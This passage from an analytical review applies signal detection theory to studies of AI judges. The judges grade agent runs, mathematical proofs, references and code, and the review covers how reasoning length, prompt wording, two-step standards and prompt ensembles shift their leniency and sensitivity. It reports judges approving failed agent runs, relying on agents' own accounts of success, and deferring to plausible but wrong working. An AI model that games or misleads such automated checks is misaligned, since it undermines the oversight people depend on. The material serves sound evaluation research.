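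They also tested the explanation with an experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same runs with no written reasoning, with an instruction to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), and with its built-in thinking mode on. It saw the screenshots and actions from the whole run and labeled it a success, partial success or failure. Only "success" counted as approval. Scripts with access to the state of the website or computer supplied the correct verdicts. The table gives the results, with d' and c calculated from the published rates, and includes a two-step method discussed below.

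| Test set | Setting | Flawed runs rejected | Sound runs rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | No reasoning | 44% | 9% | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| VisualWebArena | Chain of thought | 47% | 10% | 1.21 | 0.68 |
| VisualWebArena | Thinking on | 55% | 10% | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| VisualWebArena | Two-step | 71% | 16% | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| VisualWebArena | Two-step, thinking on | 70% | 14% | 1.60 | 0.28 |
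| OSWorld | No reasoning | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| OSWorld | Chain of thought | 63% | 3% | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| OSWorld | Thinking on | 73% | 5% | 2.26 | 0.52 |
| OSWorld | Two-step | 81% | 8% | 2.28 | 0.26 |
| OSWorld | Two-step, thinking on | 86% | 9% | 2.42 | 0.13 |

On VisualWebArena, thinking raised the share of failed runs the judge caught from 44% to 55% and left the false alarm rate at about 10%. The judge became better at telling failed runs from successful ones (d' rose from 1.19 to 1.41) and somewhat less lenient (c fell from 0.75 to 0.58). With roughly 480 failed runs, the 11-point rise in detection is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in d' is less certain because it is only about 1.5 standard errors, if we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent.

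On OSWorld, detection of failed runs rose from 60% to 73%, and false alarms rose from 3% to 5%. Taken at face value, these figures mostly reflect a stricter threshold, since d' hardly changed. But only about 80 of the OSWorld runs were successful, so the increase in false alarms amounts to one or two runs.

If reasoning mainly led the judge to rationalize approval, we would expect the opposite of both results. A trace that defends a failed run is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning caused the approval. The judge approved 56% of the failed runs on VisualWebArena when it wrote no reasoning, so it would probably have approved many of the same runs anyway. Reasoning may still have led it to approve some runs that it would otherwise have rejected. If so, the reasoning corrected more false approvals than it created.

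As Andrade and colleagues stress, agreement bias survives extra reasoning. With thinking on, the judge still approved 45% of failed runs on VisualWebArena. Thinking barely helped another model, Qwen3-235B. Across both test sets, its detection rate rose from 51% to 53% and its d' stayed at about 1.5.

Gemini's improvement may also have come from something other than longer reasoning. On VisualWebArena, asking it to reason step by step raised its detection rate by only three points, and using its thinking mode added eight more. Developers train models to use their thinking mode well, so the larger gain could reflect better reasoning, not just more of it. The choice of labels mattered as much as thinking did. When the judge reasoned step by step, removing the label for partial success and leaving only success and failure lowered its detection rate from 47% to 36%.

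### Writing down what success looks like

Andrade and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the order in which the judge worked. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot and describes in general terms what a successful run would involve. It then receives the full run together with its own description and gives a verdict. For the shopping task, the judge might write that the agent should sort the products by price, which would make it harder to overlook that the agent never did.

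Without the thinking mode, the two-step method detected 71% of failed runs on VisualWebArena, 16 percentage points more than thinking alone. Adding thinking to the method made no further difference on VisualWebArena but helped on OSWorld. The method also improved GPT-5, which already had its maximum thinking budget. Across both test sets, GPT-5's detection rate rose from 78% to 87% and its false alarm rate from 14% to 15%. Its c fell from 0.15 to just below zero, so it no longer leaned towards approval.

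The two-step judge also writes more text, so this comparison doesn't test order alone. But Andrade and colleagues found that performance got worse when the judge wrote the description and the verdict in a single step, because it tended to fit the description to the run it was judging. Timing matters here much as it did in Tetlock's experiments on accountability. Seeing the candidate before settling the standard seems to bias judges towards it. Thinking afterwards corrects some of that bias, but less than settling the standard beforehand does.

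The two-step judge had a false alarm rate of 16% on VisualWebArena, compared with 10% for chain of thought. Some of these false alarms are disputable because the scripts check only certain features of a run. For example, an agent that buys the first search result passes if that product happens to be the cheapest. The two-step judge may reject the run because the agent never confirmed the price, and the rejection then counts as a false alarm.

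The extra strictness did little harm in practice. Andrade and colleagues had the judge review an agent's work on VisualWebArena whenever the agent declared that it had finished, and return the work with comments if the task seemed incomplete. The agent alone completed 45% of tasks. An ordinary judge raised this to 46% and a two-step judge to 54%, at 2.2 times the agent's original token use. The two-step judge wrongly rejected finished work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still succeeded in most of these cases, and only 0.8% of all tasks went from success to failure.

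### Grading mathematical proofs

Extra time should help a judge more with a proof than with a shopping trip, because a proof has more to check. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hard2Verify* on 200 solutions that leading models had written for recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, counting any step that depended on an earlier mistake as incorrect. The judge had to do the same without a reference solution.

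Three models judged the steps at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Pandit and colleagues scored them by balanced F1, which is the harmonic mean of the detection rate D and the share of correct steps approved, A:

balanced F1 = 2DA / (D + A)

Gpt-oss-20B's score rose from 59.7 at low effort to 70.9 at high effort, and gpt-oss-120B's rose from 61.5 to 74.6. GPT-5's score rose by 12.3% in relative terms, to 85.8.

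A higher balanced F1 could come from rejecting more incorrect steps or approving more correct ones, and Pandit and colleagues report the two error rates separately only for high effort. At high effort, gpt-oss-120B rejected 62% of incorrect steps and approved 94.5% of correct ones. If it approved correct steps equally often at low effort, its score of 61.5 there implies that it rejected only about 46% of incorrect steps. Under the same assumption, the share of incorrect steps rejected rose from about 44% at low effort to 57% at high effort for gpt-oss-20B, and from about 64% to 79% for GPT-5.

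Longer thinking very likely made these judges find more errors. If gpt-oss-120B's detection rate had been 62% at low effort too, it would have had to reject 39% of correct steps at that setting. None of the 23 general-purpose models in the study rejected more than 16%. The weak judges failed by approving nearly everything. GPT-4.1, for example, approved 98% of correct steps and 86% of incorrect ones.

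Pandit and colleagues also looked at what one judge, Seed-OSS-36B, wrote about steps it wrongly approved. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only a single input. The judge approved the step without mentioning the gap. It seems to have overlooked the problem, a kind of mistake that more time can fix, rather than noticing it and explaining it away as a rationalizing judge would.

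Extra effort apparently helps only when it goes into one continuous examination. A majority vote over separate judgments can't recover a fault that most of them miss. Pandit and colleagues found that majority votes over 4 to 16 low-effort judgments from gpt-oss-20B scored hardly better than one judgment. Andrade and colleagues found similarly little gain from eight votes per run on VisualWebArena, where detection went from 47% to 48% with chain of thought and stayed at 55% with thinking.

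In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human graders on 84% of verdicts both at its default effort and at a setting with about four times as much reasoning. The judge had a reference solution, and a proof passed if it scored at least 6 points out of 7. The paper doesn't list Gemini's error rates at the two settings, but readers can calculate them from its other figures.

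Of the 200 proofs, 57 were sound. The judge's agreement was 84% at both settings, so it made 32 errors at each. The paper's F1 score for passing proofs equals 2T / (2T + 32), where T is the number of sound proofs that the judge approved. The score was 0.771 at the default setting and 0.761 at the higher one, so T fell from 54 to 51.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flawed proofs approved, of 143 | Sound proofs rejected, of 57 |
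|---|---|---|
| Default, about 2,400 reasoning tokens | 29 | 3 |
| High, about 10,400 reasoning tokens | 26 | 6 |

The paper's chance-corrected agreement scores match these counts. Total approvals fell from 83 to 77 and ten verdicts changed, so eight must have changed from approval to rejection and two from rejection to approval. This could be chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time if both directions were equally likely. But if the extra reasoning had any effect, it made this judge slightly stricter, so the unchanged agreement does not mask a drift towards approval.

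GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose much more, from 72% to 84%, but on a different sample of 200 proofs. According to the paper's totals, 63 of these were sound, so a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 68.5%, only 3.5 points below GPT-OSS-120B with minimal thinking. On the other sample, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement at the highest setting varied between 83% and 88% over four runs, so a 12-point rise is well outside ordinary variation. The two error rates behind the rise can't be worked out.

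Some of the false approvals in this study are also less serious than the term suggests. The judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, so they had to round up or down when a proof deserved 4 or 5. Under the strictest way of combining three cheap judges, human graders had given 4 or 5 points to 32 of the 45 falsely approved proofs.

### Smaller gains for stronger judges

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested newer and stronger judges. They collected 1,019 agent runs on websites, phones and desktop computers, 440 of them successful. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The 27 judges read the agent's actions and stated reasoning in full but saw only the last five screenshots. Sun and colleagues compared different amounts of thinking for five of the judges.

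| Judge | Change in setting | Accuracy before | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | thinking off to on | 77.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | thinking off to on | 85.8% | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | extra-high to maximum effort | 87.7% | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | extra-high to maximum effort | 89.5% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | medium to extra-high effort | 89.0% | 1.4 |

Every judge improved with more thinking. Sun and colleagues conclude that extra deliberation recovers what a weak judge loses by thinking too little but does not much improve the best judges. The comparison is uneven because the two Claude models were already thinking hard at the lower setting and had less to gain. The Qwen3.5-397B result is better evidence for the conclusion because that model went from no thinking to thinking and still gained less than a point.

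These figures measure only accuracy, so they usually don't show whether false approvals or false alarms fell. Qwen3-VL-8B is an exception. Without thinking, it rejected about one of the 440 successful runs and approved 40% of the failed ones, so nearly all of its roughly 230 errors were false approvals. Its 2.8-point gain in accuracy must therefore have come from rejecting more failed runs, which means its detection rate rose by at least about five points.

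GPT-5.5's improvement is about 14 more correct verdicts out of 1,019. At high effort, the middle of its three settings, its errors were already fairly balanced, as it approved 12% of failed runs and rejected 8% of successful ones. Individual verdicts are also noisy. When Sun and colleagues had the same judges evaluate the same runs repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of words, 6–9% of verdicts changed, although overall accuracy stayed stable. The ten changes out of 200 in Gemini's proof grading are no more than we would expect from such noise.

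Leniency remained the main problem. False approvals outnumbered false alarms by about three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one for the strongest. Two-thirds of all errors were approvals of an incomplete task. In a separate test on OSWorld, Sun and colleagues pooled the verdicts of eight judges and found that 88% of errors were false approvals. Accuracy there fell from 76% to 57% on runs longer than 16 steps.

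Sun and colleagues attribute that fall to missing evidence, because the last five screenshots can't confirm that an agent completed a long task. Thinking longer about the same screenshots can't make up for this. But when Sun and colleagues varied the number of screenshots from one to sixteen on their own runs, accuracy changed by only two or three points and showed no trend, so missing screenshots are unlikely to explain most of the leniency.

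Their other explanation is that judges rely on the agent's own account. Removing all the text about the agent's actions and reasoning changed 22.7% of verdicts, about three times as many as any change to the images. But it also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so the text evidently contains a lot of useful evidence. The test doesn't show how often false claims of success in the text misled the judge.

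### Small judges that did better with one word

*SLMJury* reports the clearest result in the other direction. Thirteen small models judged answers written by two other models, both with one-word verdicts and with reasoned ones. Eight of the 13 judges were more accurate with one-word verdicts on three sets of mathematics problems, but eight were more accurate with reasoning on three sets of general questions. One of the biggest gains was on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, where reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%.

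Qwen2.5-3B lost the most accuracy from reasoning when it judged mathematics. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus, a set of modified school problems, and from 91% to 80% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *SLMJury* reports that the errors were concentrated on answers where the student's working was partly correct but the final answer was wrong. It attributes them to "reasoning sycophancy", in which the judge follows the student's plausible steps and ends up deferring to them. If this explanation is right, longer reasoning led the judge to approve wrong answers.

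The experiment does not establish this, because it changed the judge's task as well as its time. The judges had a reference answer in both conditions, so marking a mathematics answer required little more than comparing two numbers. The prompt for the one-word verdict told the judge to look only at the final answer. For a reasoned verdict, the judge had to work step by step, which encourages it to read the student's working. The Qwen3 models also switched to their thinking mode and chose words more randomly. A fair test of time would allow thousands of tokens and still tell the judge to look only at the final answer.

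*SLMJury* also decides whether a verdict is right by comparing only the student's final answer, not the working, with the reference. If a judge reads the working carefully and rejects a solution that contains a mistake but reaches the correct number, the rejection counts as an error. Some of the apparent drop in accuracy with reasoning may therefore reflect a stricter standard of correctness.

The accuracy figures don't show which kind of error increased. On GSM8K, the original set of school problems, the two students solved 95% and 82% of the problems, so only about 11% of candidates were flawed. Reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on that set from 96.1% to 92.9%. If false alarms caused the whole decline, the judge rejected an additional 3.5% or so of the correct answers. If false approvals caused it, the share of flawed answers it caught fell by about 29 points. Either is possible,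 but the first requires a much smaller change in behaviour. The paper's description of misleading steps concerns only this judge and gives no count of the errors. Its breakdown into false approvals and false alarms covers only one-word verdicts, where 60–65% of the top three judges' errors were false approvals.

On mathematics, all eight judges whose one-word verdicts averaged 94% accuracy or more over the three sets got worse with reasoning, and all five that averaged below 90% got better. *SLMJury* attributes the effect to the type of task and not to the judge's ability, but this split suggests a simpler explanation based on ability. A judge that can already compare two numbers almost without error has little to gain from longer reasoning, which also gives it new ways to go wrong. Similarly, Tetlock and Boettger found that irrelevant information had more influence on people who were thinking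 harder.

Another part of the study shows that longer reasoning can produce extra false alarms. The researchers gave some judges a persona, such as a strict or lenient marker. With reasoning, the strict persona lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini from 88% to 76%, because the judge rejected more correct answers. With one-word verdicts, the same persona lowered its accuracy by less than two points. Across the five judges tested at both lengths, reasoning increased the variation between personas for three and reduced it for two.

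*SLMJury* therefore gives good reason not to spend extra compute on long reasoning when a judge only has to match an answer to a key. It provides much less evidence about judges that have to find the faults themselves. In Pandit and colleagues' experiment, where judges had no reference solution, every judge improved on mathematics when it thought for longer.

### Judges that compare two answers

Studies of pairwise comparison also suggest that reasoning helps judges distinguish good work from bad. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found that reasoning improved the judgments of small Qwen3 models. In *SLMJury*, however, some of these models did worse on mathematics with reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* found that the benefit depended on whether the task required verification.

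Signal detection theory makes it precise why such studies can't measure leniency. A judge that always picks the answer with less evidence of a fault will choose correctly with probability

Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ is the inverse of the function z. The criterion c does not appear in the formula.

In Andrade and colleagues' results on OSWorld, moving from chain of thought to the two-step method cut the judge's false approvals from 37% to 19% when it judged one run at a time, though d' rose only from 2.21 to 2.28. Comparing pairs of runs, one failed and one successful, can hide a change like this, since the formula predicts that the same judge's accuracy on such pairs would have risen only from 94% to 95%.

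## Experiments that change the instruction from verifying to finding faults

A developer whose judge approves too much can tell it to look for errors. This takes less compute than extra thinking time and usually raises the detection rate. But if c falls and d' doesn't rise, the judge is reporting errors more readily without getting better at finding them.

### What the prompts ask for

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on proofs of olympiad problems and includes the full prompts. Three of the prompts call for a verdict of correct or incorrect, but their wording differs enough to change the judge's task.

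| Prompt | What the judge must do | When it must reject |
|---|---|---|
| Verify ("Standard") | Analyse the proof and explain why it is correct or incorrect | The logic is unsound or the final answer is wrong |
| Find the errors ("First Error Finder") | Act as a strict grader, check each step in order, then stop at the first bad one and quote it | Any step is wrong or makes an unjustified leap |
| Explain and fix ("Proof Repair") | Ask of each step what would have to change if it were wrong, and name the repairs | The proof needs any specific repair |

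The verify prompt lets the judge fill its trace with reasons why the proof works. Under the error-finding prompt, the judge can approve only after checking every step. The repair prompt makes it suppose that each step is wrong, much as Lord, Lepper and Preston had people suppose that a study had found the opposite. But the error-finding and repair prompts also change the standard, because an unjustified leap is now enough for rejection, and a judge asked for repairs can find something to repair in almost any proof. If rejections go up, the judge may be searching better or counting more things as faults.

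### Telling the judge that there are errors

The mildest change is to tell the model that there are errors instead of asking whether there are any. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested this with ErrorBench, a set of 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had marked three to seven errors in each passage. Six models listed the errors under five prompts. The table shows how many more errors they reported, on average, than the annotator had marked.

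| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this text have errors? | +1.2 | +7.3 | +0.2 | +2.9 | −2.1 | −2.8 |
| This text has errors; find them | +2.1 | +7.9 | +0.7 | +2.7 | −2.3 | −2.7 |
| It has exactly N errors (true number) | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.4 | −2.8 |
| It has exactly N + 2 errors | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +1.9 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
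| It has exactly N − 2 errors | −1.7 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −3.0 |

Telling the models that errors existed made little difference to how many they reported. The change was statistically significant only for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which each reported about 0.6 more errors per passage. Stating a number had far more influence. When the stated number rose by four, from two too few to two too many, the GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors, while the Gemini models' counts hardly changed.

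The models reported more errors, but the extra reports were mostly no better. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o at first found one genuine error. When told that there were six, it repeated that correction and added five baseless ones, including four for nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. Yang also had the models rewrite 83 of the passages and compared their corrections with those of two annotators. Stating the true number of errors raised the score for reporting the right number by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score for making the right corrections by only 0.04.

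ErrorBench has no error-free passages, so its results can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, d' or c. Still, the number of complaints changed with the instruction while the models' ability to locate errors barely changed, as a shift in threshold would produce. The prompt that understated the number of errors supports this reading. Compared with the neutral question, it improved a score that penalizes invented errors more than missed ones, from 0.36 to 0.44 for GPT-4o and from 0.43 to 0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently because the models dropped their weakest complaints first.

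*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) measured false alarms directly, on solutions to mathematics problems that people had checked and found correct. A sentence urging strictness raised the false-alarm rate of Qwen3.6-35B by 12 percentage points. The rate fell by 14 points for Ministral-3-14B and by four for Qwen3.6-27B with a sentence stating that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers are criticized more for a needless report than for a missed error. Two Gemma models responded to neither sentence.

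A judge can evidently invent grounds for rejection as well as for approval. One of the researchers went through 50 false alarms that Ministral had raised under a neutral prompt, to check whether they just reflected higher standards. In 41 cases the complaint was wrong, and in only eight could a stricter reader have defended it. One complaint described a calculation as correct and then as "logically inconsistent".

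### Strict prompts for proofs

Naik and colleagues first compared three general-purpose prompts on six models, without giving the judges a reference solution. The strictest prompt, GIMO, required a step-by-step evaluation. It reduced false approvals to close to zero for most judges but made them reject many correct proofs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct proofs accepted, fell by as much as 27.3%, for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. They suggest that a judge working step by step may miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

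A drop this large can happen even if the judge is still just as good at telling flawed proofs from sound ones. Suppose a judge has a d' of 2.5 and a neutral threshold, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 89%. If a strict prompt lowers the threshold until the judge rejects 75% of sound proofs, it will catch 99.9% of flawed ones, but its balanced accuracy will fall 27 points to 62% with no change in d'.

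Naik and colleagues then looked at why GPT-OSS-120B approved flawed proofs under the verify prompt. Sometimes it repeated a faulty step and declared it valid. In other cases it noticed that an argument was missing, made one up, and approved the proof as if the author had supplied it. This is close to the rationalization that people fear. The repair prompt makes use of this habit by requiring the judge to reject any proof it has to mend.

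To overcome these failures, the researchers had Claude Code, a coding agent, repeatedly revise a set of prompts. For each of 140 flawed proofs, they wanted at least one prompt to lead the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to the actual error. A rejection for the wrong reason did not count. GPT-5 Mini had described the errors beforehand using correct solutions, and the researchers checked 15 of its descriptions. The search ended with twelve prompts that together exposed the error in 137 of the proofs. No single prompt came close to that number, and the strictest, "Extreme Skeptic", which instructed the judge to assume that the proof was wrong and reject it on any doubt, exposed 108.

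The judge could therefore find many faults that it had overlooked when asked only to verify. But on a full set of 1,000 proofs, the rate of false alarms on correct proofs reached 37.3%. With stricter prompts, the judge caught more flawed proofs but also rejected more correct ones, while with narrow prompts, such as one to look only for false lemmas, it did less of both. It approved more flawed proofs with the verify prompt than with any other.

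### Combining narrow prompts

A second automated search fixed this by looking for the combination of prompts with the highest balanced accuracy. The winning ensemble makes twelve calls to the judge. Five use the same general grading prompt, and seven use specialized ones that check, for instance, whether each theorem's conditions hold or whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asked. It accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. The new sceptical prompt is also milder. It tells the judge to find "only real flaws, not nitpicks" and allows small gaps that a reader could easily fill.

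With this ensemble, GPT-OSS-120B approved 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of sound ones, which gives a d' of 2.16 and a c of zero. A single prompt that wrongly rejected 37.3% of sound proofs would have to catch about 97% of flawed ones to match that d'. Both error rates were lower than with an ordinary prompt, so the ensemble improved sensitivity rather than just moving the threshold. It also worked for models the researchers had not tuned it on. For example, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs rose from 75.5% to 85.2%.

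The twelve calls seem to help because each one checks for something different. The extra computation doesn't explain the gain, since running the best single prompt twelve times did worse, even with the voting threshold chosen in hindsight. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Twelve copies of the same prompt tend to miss the same fault. With specialized prompts, an unfounded objection from one usually has no effect, because four more prompts would also have to reject.

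### Naming the faults to look for

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found that a short list of error types in a single prompt can also help a judge find errors. They planted one error in each step-by-step moral judgment about a captioned picture. They removed a necessary step (an omission), made one step contradict another, or added a detail that was not in the picture. With a generic prompt, the judge had only to decide whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. A second prompt defined the three error types, and a third added an instruction to check for missing premises. The d' and c values in the table were calculated from the published rates.

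| Prompt | False alarms | Omissions found | d' for omissions | c for omissions | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 0.35 | 0.67 | 75% | 82% |
| List of error types | 20% | 79% | 1.65 | 0.02 | 98% | 99% |
| Aimed at omissions | 50% | 90% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 82% | 80% |

The list raised the detection of omissions by 48 points without increasing false alarms, so the judge's sensitivity (d') rose sharply. The prompt aimed at omissions added another 11 points, but d' fell because the judge began flagging omissions in sound reasoning, which raised false alarms from 20% to 50%. The judge also did worse on contradictions and invented details, perhaps partly because it labeled them as omissions.

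The test somewhat favours the list. While preparing the material, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check each item against the same error types, and they redid any edit where it could not find the intended error. The list also named exactly the faults they had planted, whereas a developer rarely knows in advance what will be wrong. Still, a better question seemed to help more than repetition. In a separate check on 50 omissions, a judge called five times caught only 42% of them at least once.

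*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports a less favourable result. The judges had to distinguish real bibliographic references from fabricated or altered ones without looking anything up. The default prompt included a list of error types, and a variant left it out. Four models judged the same 150 references, 81 of them flawed.

| Judge | List of error types | Flawed rejected | Sound rejected | d' | c |
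|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 74% | 10% | 1.93 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 91% | 12% | 2.50 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | no | 80% | 42% | 1.05 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | yes | 91% | 58% | 1.16 | −0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | no | 94% | 77% | 0.81 | −1.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | yes | 98% | 90% | 0.68 | −1.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 37% | 9% | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 47% | 13% | 1.05 | 0.60 |

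The list made all four judges stricter, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have become more sensitive. Its rise in d' is about 1.5 standard errors, if we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent. Other wordings also mainly changed the threshold. A compressed version of the default prompt cut GPT-5.1's false alarms from 58% to 21% and its detection rate from 91% to 72%. Its c rose from −0.78 to 0.11, while its d' rose only from 1.16 to 1.38.

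The two studies' results probably differ because of where the evidence is. A reader who checks for a missing premise can see from the text that it is missing, so an instruction can lead the judge to a fault it would otherwise have passed over. But the text doesn't show whether a plausible reference exists. The judge has to know that already, and an instruction can't supply the knowledge.

Kim and colleagues also used an automated method to rewrite Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt to maximize balanced accuracy. On 831 new references, the rewritten prompt reduced false alarms from 47% to 22% and detection from 87% to 75%. It corrected an overly strict threshold (c went from −0.53 to 0.05) but raised sensitivity (d') only from 1.21 to 1.42. Claude Opus 4.7 had a d' of 2.11 with the ordinary prompt.

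### Asking for explanations and repairs

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models to judge whether programs met their written specifications, without running them. When the prompt also demanded an explanation and a fix, the models rejected more correct programs and approved fewer faulty ones. This suggests a lower threshold for rejecting programs, which is how Jin and Chen interpret it, but the models' ability to tell correct programs from faulty ones may also have changed. The models' explanations were not always reliable, because they were better at recognizing a program's symptoms than at identifying the cause.

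Jin and Chen's remedy is a filter that uses the proposed fix as evidence. To check a complaint, it runs the original and repaired programs on additional tests and compares their behavior.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that requiring a fix in the same answer changes the answer's format as well as the task. They kept the wording of the current task identical across conditions and varied what came before it. In one condition, the judge had audited and repaired a different solution earlier in the conversation. In another, it had completed an unrelated exchange of the same length. They tested three models without extended reasoning, using five wordings of the request.

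The earlier repair made judges more lenient. It lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with the unrelated exchange, in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The next table compares the earlier repair with no earlier conversation, for the main wording, with d' and c again calculated from the rates.

| Judge | Earlier audit and repair | Flawed rejected | Sound rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
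| Qwen3.6-27B | no | 90.8% | 18.5% | 2.22 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | yes | 90.5% | 15.7% | 2.32 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | no | 90.1% | 23.2% | 2.02 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | yes | 88.5% | 19.7% | 2.05 | −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | no | 96.9% | 69.1% | 1.37 | −1.18 |
| Ministral-3-14B | yes | 95.7% | 62.6% | 1.40 | −1.02 |

After correction for multiple tests, the shift in criterion was significant in 13 of the 15 combinations, and the change in d' was significant in none. A small gain in discrimination remains possible, because the estimates of d' mostly rose and the test for d' was only half as sensitive as the test for the criterion. The leniency was useful here because all three judges had been rejecting too much. The same shift would harm a judge that already approves too readily. The shift may not occur in every model. One of the Gemma models, which the researchers had excluded for not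 responding to instructions about strictness, raised slightly more false alarms after an earlier repair.

When Ministral had found and corrected a real error earlier on, its false alarms fell by a further four to six points, so the judges were not simply learning from the earlier example that solutions tend to be sound. By contrast, statements about future duties, including various kinds of repair, detectably changed d' on the two Qwen models in 13 combinations of model, wording and statement, and worsened it in all 13. Making the judge responsible for repairs therefore does not reliably make it search better.

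### Does a critical instruction change what longer thinking does?

Most of these experiments used a single amount of thinking, so they can't show whether an instruction to find faults changes the effect of thinking longer. In the drift model, an instruction that raised the weight a judge gives to signs of a fault from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut the judge's false approvals by 25 points after ten steps of thought and by 85 points after 100. If the instruction only started the judge closer to rejection, its effect would fade with more steps. An experiment with one thinking budget could not distinguish these two cases.

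A proper test would have a judge evaluate the same candidates with a verify prompt and an error-finding prompt, each at a low and a high budget, and would report both error rates for all four combinations. None of the studies described so far does all of this.

Kim and colleagues varied the instruction's wording and the token budget in separate experiments. In the budget experiment, they gave three models 100 references, 70 of them flawed. GPT-5.5 caught seven with a limit of 256 tokens, 39 with 1,024 and 45 with 4,096. Much of this improvement came from GPT-5.5 being able to finish its answers. At the lowest limit, 66% of them broke off before a usable verdict, and the researchers counted those as approvals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always finished, caught 46, 44 and 45 as its average output doubled from 834 to 1,688 tokens, with one false alarm each time. Extra thinking had little effect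 on its sensitivity, and new wording had similarly little effect on the sensitivity of most of the other judges.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri repeated part of their experiment with reasoning switched on, which combines more thinking with an earlier repair rather than with an instruction. Reasoning alone cut false alarms from 18.5% to 6.3% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 23.2% to 5.9% for Qwen3.6-35B, so at least under a neutral prompt, these judges did not use the extra time to accumulate objections. With reasoning on, the earlier repair still moved the threshold c towards leniency, by 0.09 and 0.06, compared with about 0.06 and 0.10 without reasoning, and left d' unchanged. Reasoning did not consistently weaken or strengthen the shift, as one would expect if the earlier repair simply moved the threshold.

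Two other studies vary both the instruction and the amount of reasoning, but neither is conclusive. In *SLMJury*, long reasoning increased the effect of a strict persona on Phi-4-mini, but the five judges tested both ways showed no consistent pattern. Those judges were also given the correct answer.

Naik and colleagues come closest, because they ran all three of their general-purpose prompts on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at low and high effort. The largest loss they mention from the strict prompt was for GPT-5.2 at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort was the most accurate judge when averaged over the prompts, with a balanced accuracy of 87.7%. Both results would make sense if judges given a strict prompt raised more objections the longer they thought. But Naik and colleagues do not analyse whether the prompt's effect depends on effort, and the strict prompt changed both what counted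 as a fault and how hard the judge looked for one.

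## Experiments that divide the same effort differently

A developer with ten times as many tokens for judging could use them on one long chain of reasoning, or could have the judge read the candidate ten times and vote, check each step in a separate call, or list what the candidate should contain and then look for each item. Fresh starts might help if the judge approves flawed work because its reasoning keeps supporting its first impression, since each new pass begins without the earlier trace. But if the judge approves flawed work because it never checks the part that contains the flaw, another pass will help only if it checks something the earlier ones didn't.

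### Nine readings of the same proof

Suppose that one pass over a flawed proof catches the flaw with probability 0.4, and one pass over a sound proof raises a false alarm with probability 0.05. If nine passes are independent, the chance that a majority of them (at least five) catch the flaw is

Σ C(9, i) × 0.4^i × 0.6^(9−i), for i from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.27

A majority vote of nine passes therefore finds fewer flaws than a single pass, because most passes miss any given flaw. Rejecting a proof if any pass reports a flaw catches 1 − 0.6⁹ ≈ 99% of flaws, but it also rejects 1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37% of sound proofs.

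Real passes are not independent. A flaw that one pass overlooks is usually a hard one, so the other passes tend to overlook it too, and the 99% falls. A sound proof with one odd-looking line tends to draw the same mistaken objection again and again, so false alarms pile up on a few proofs, and the 37% falls as well. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a standard model of this for majority votes. Each candidate gets its own chance q of a given verdict, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p:

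q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

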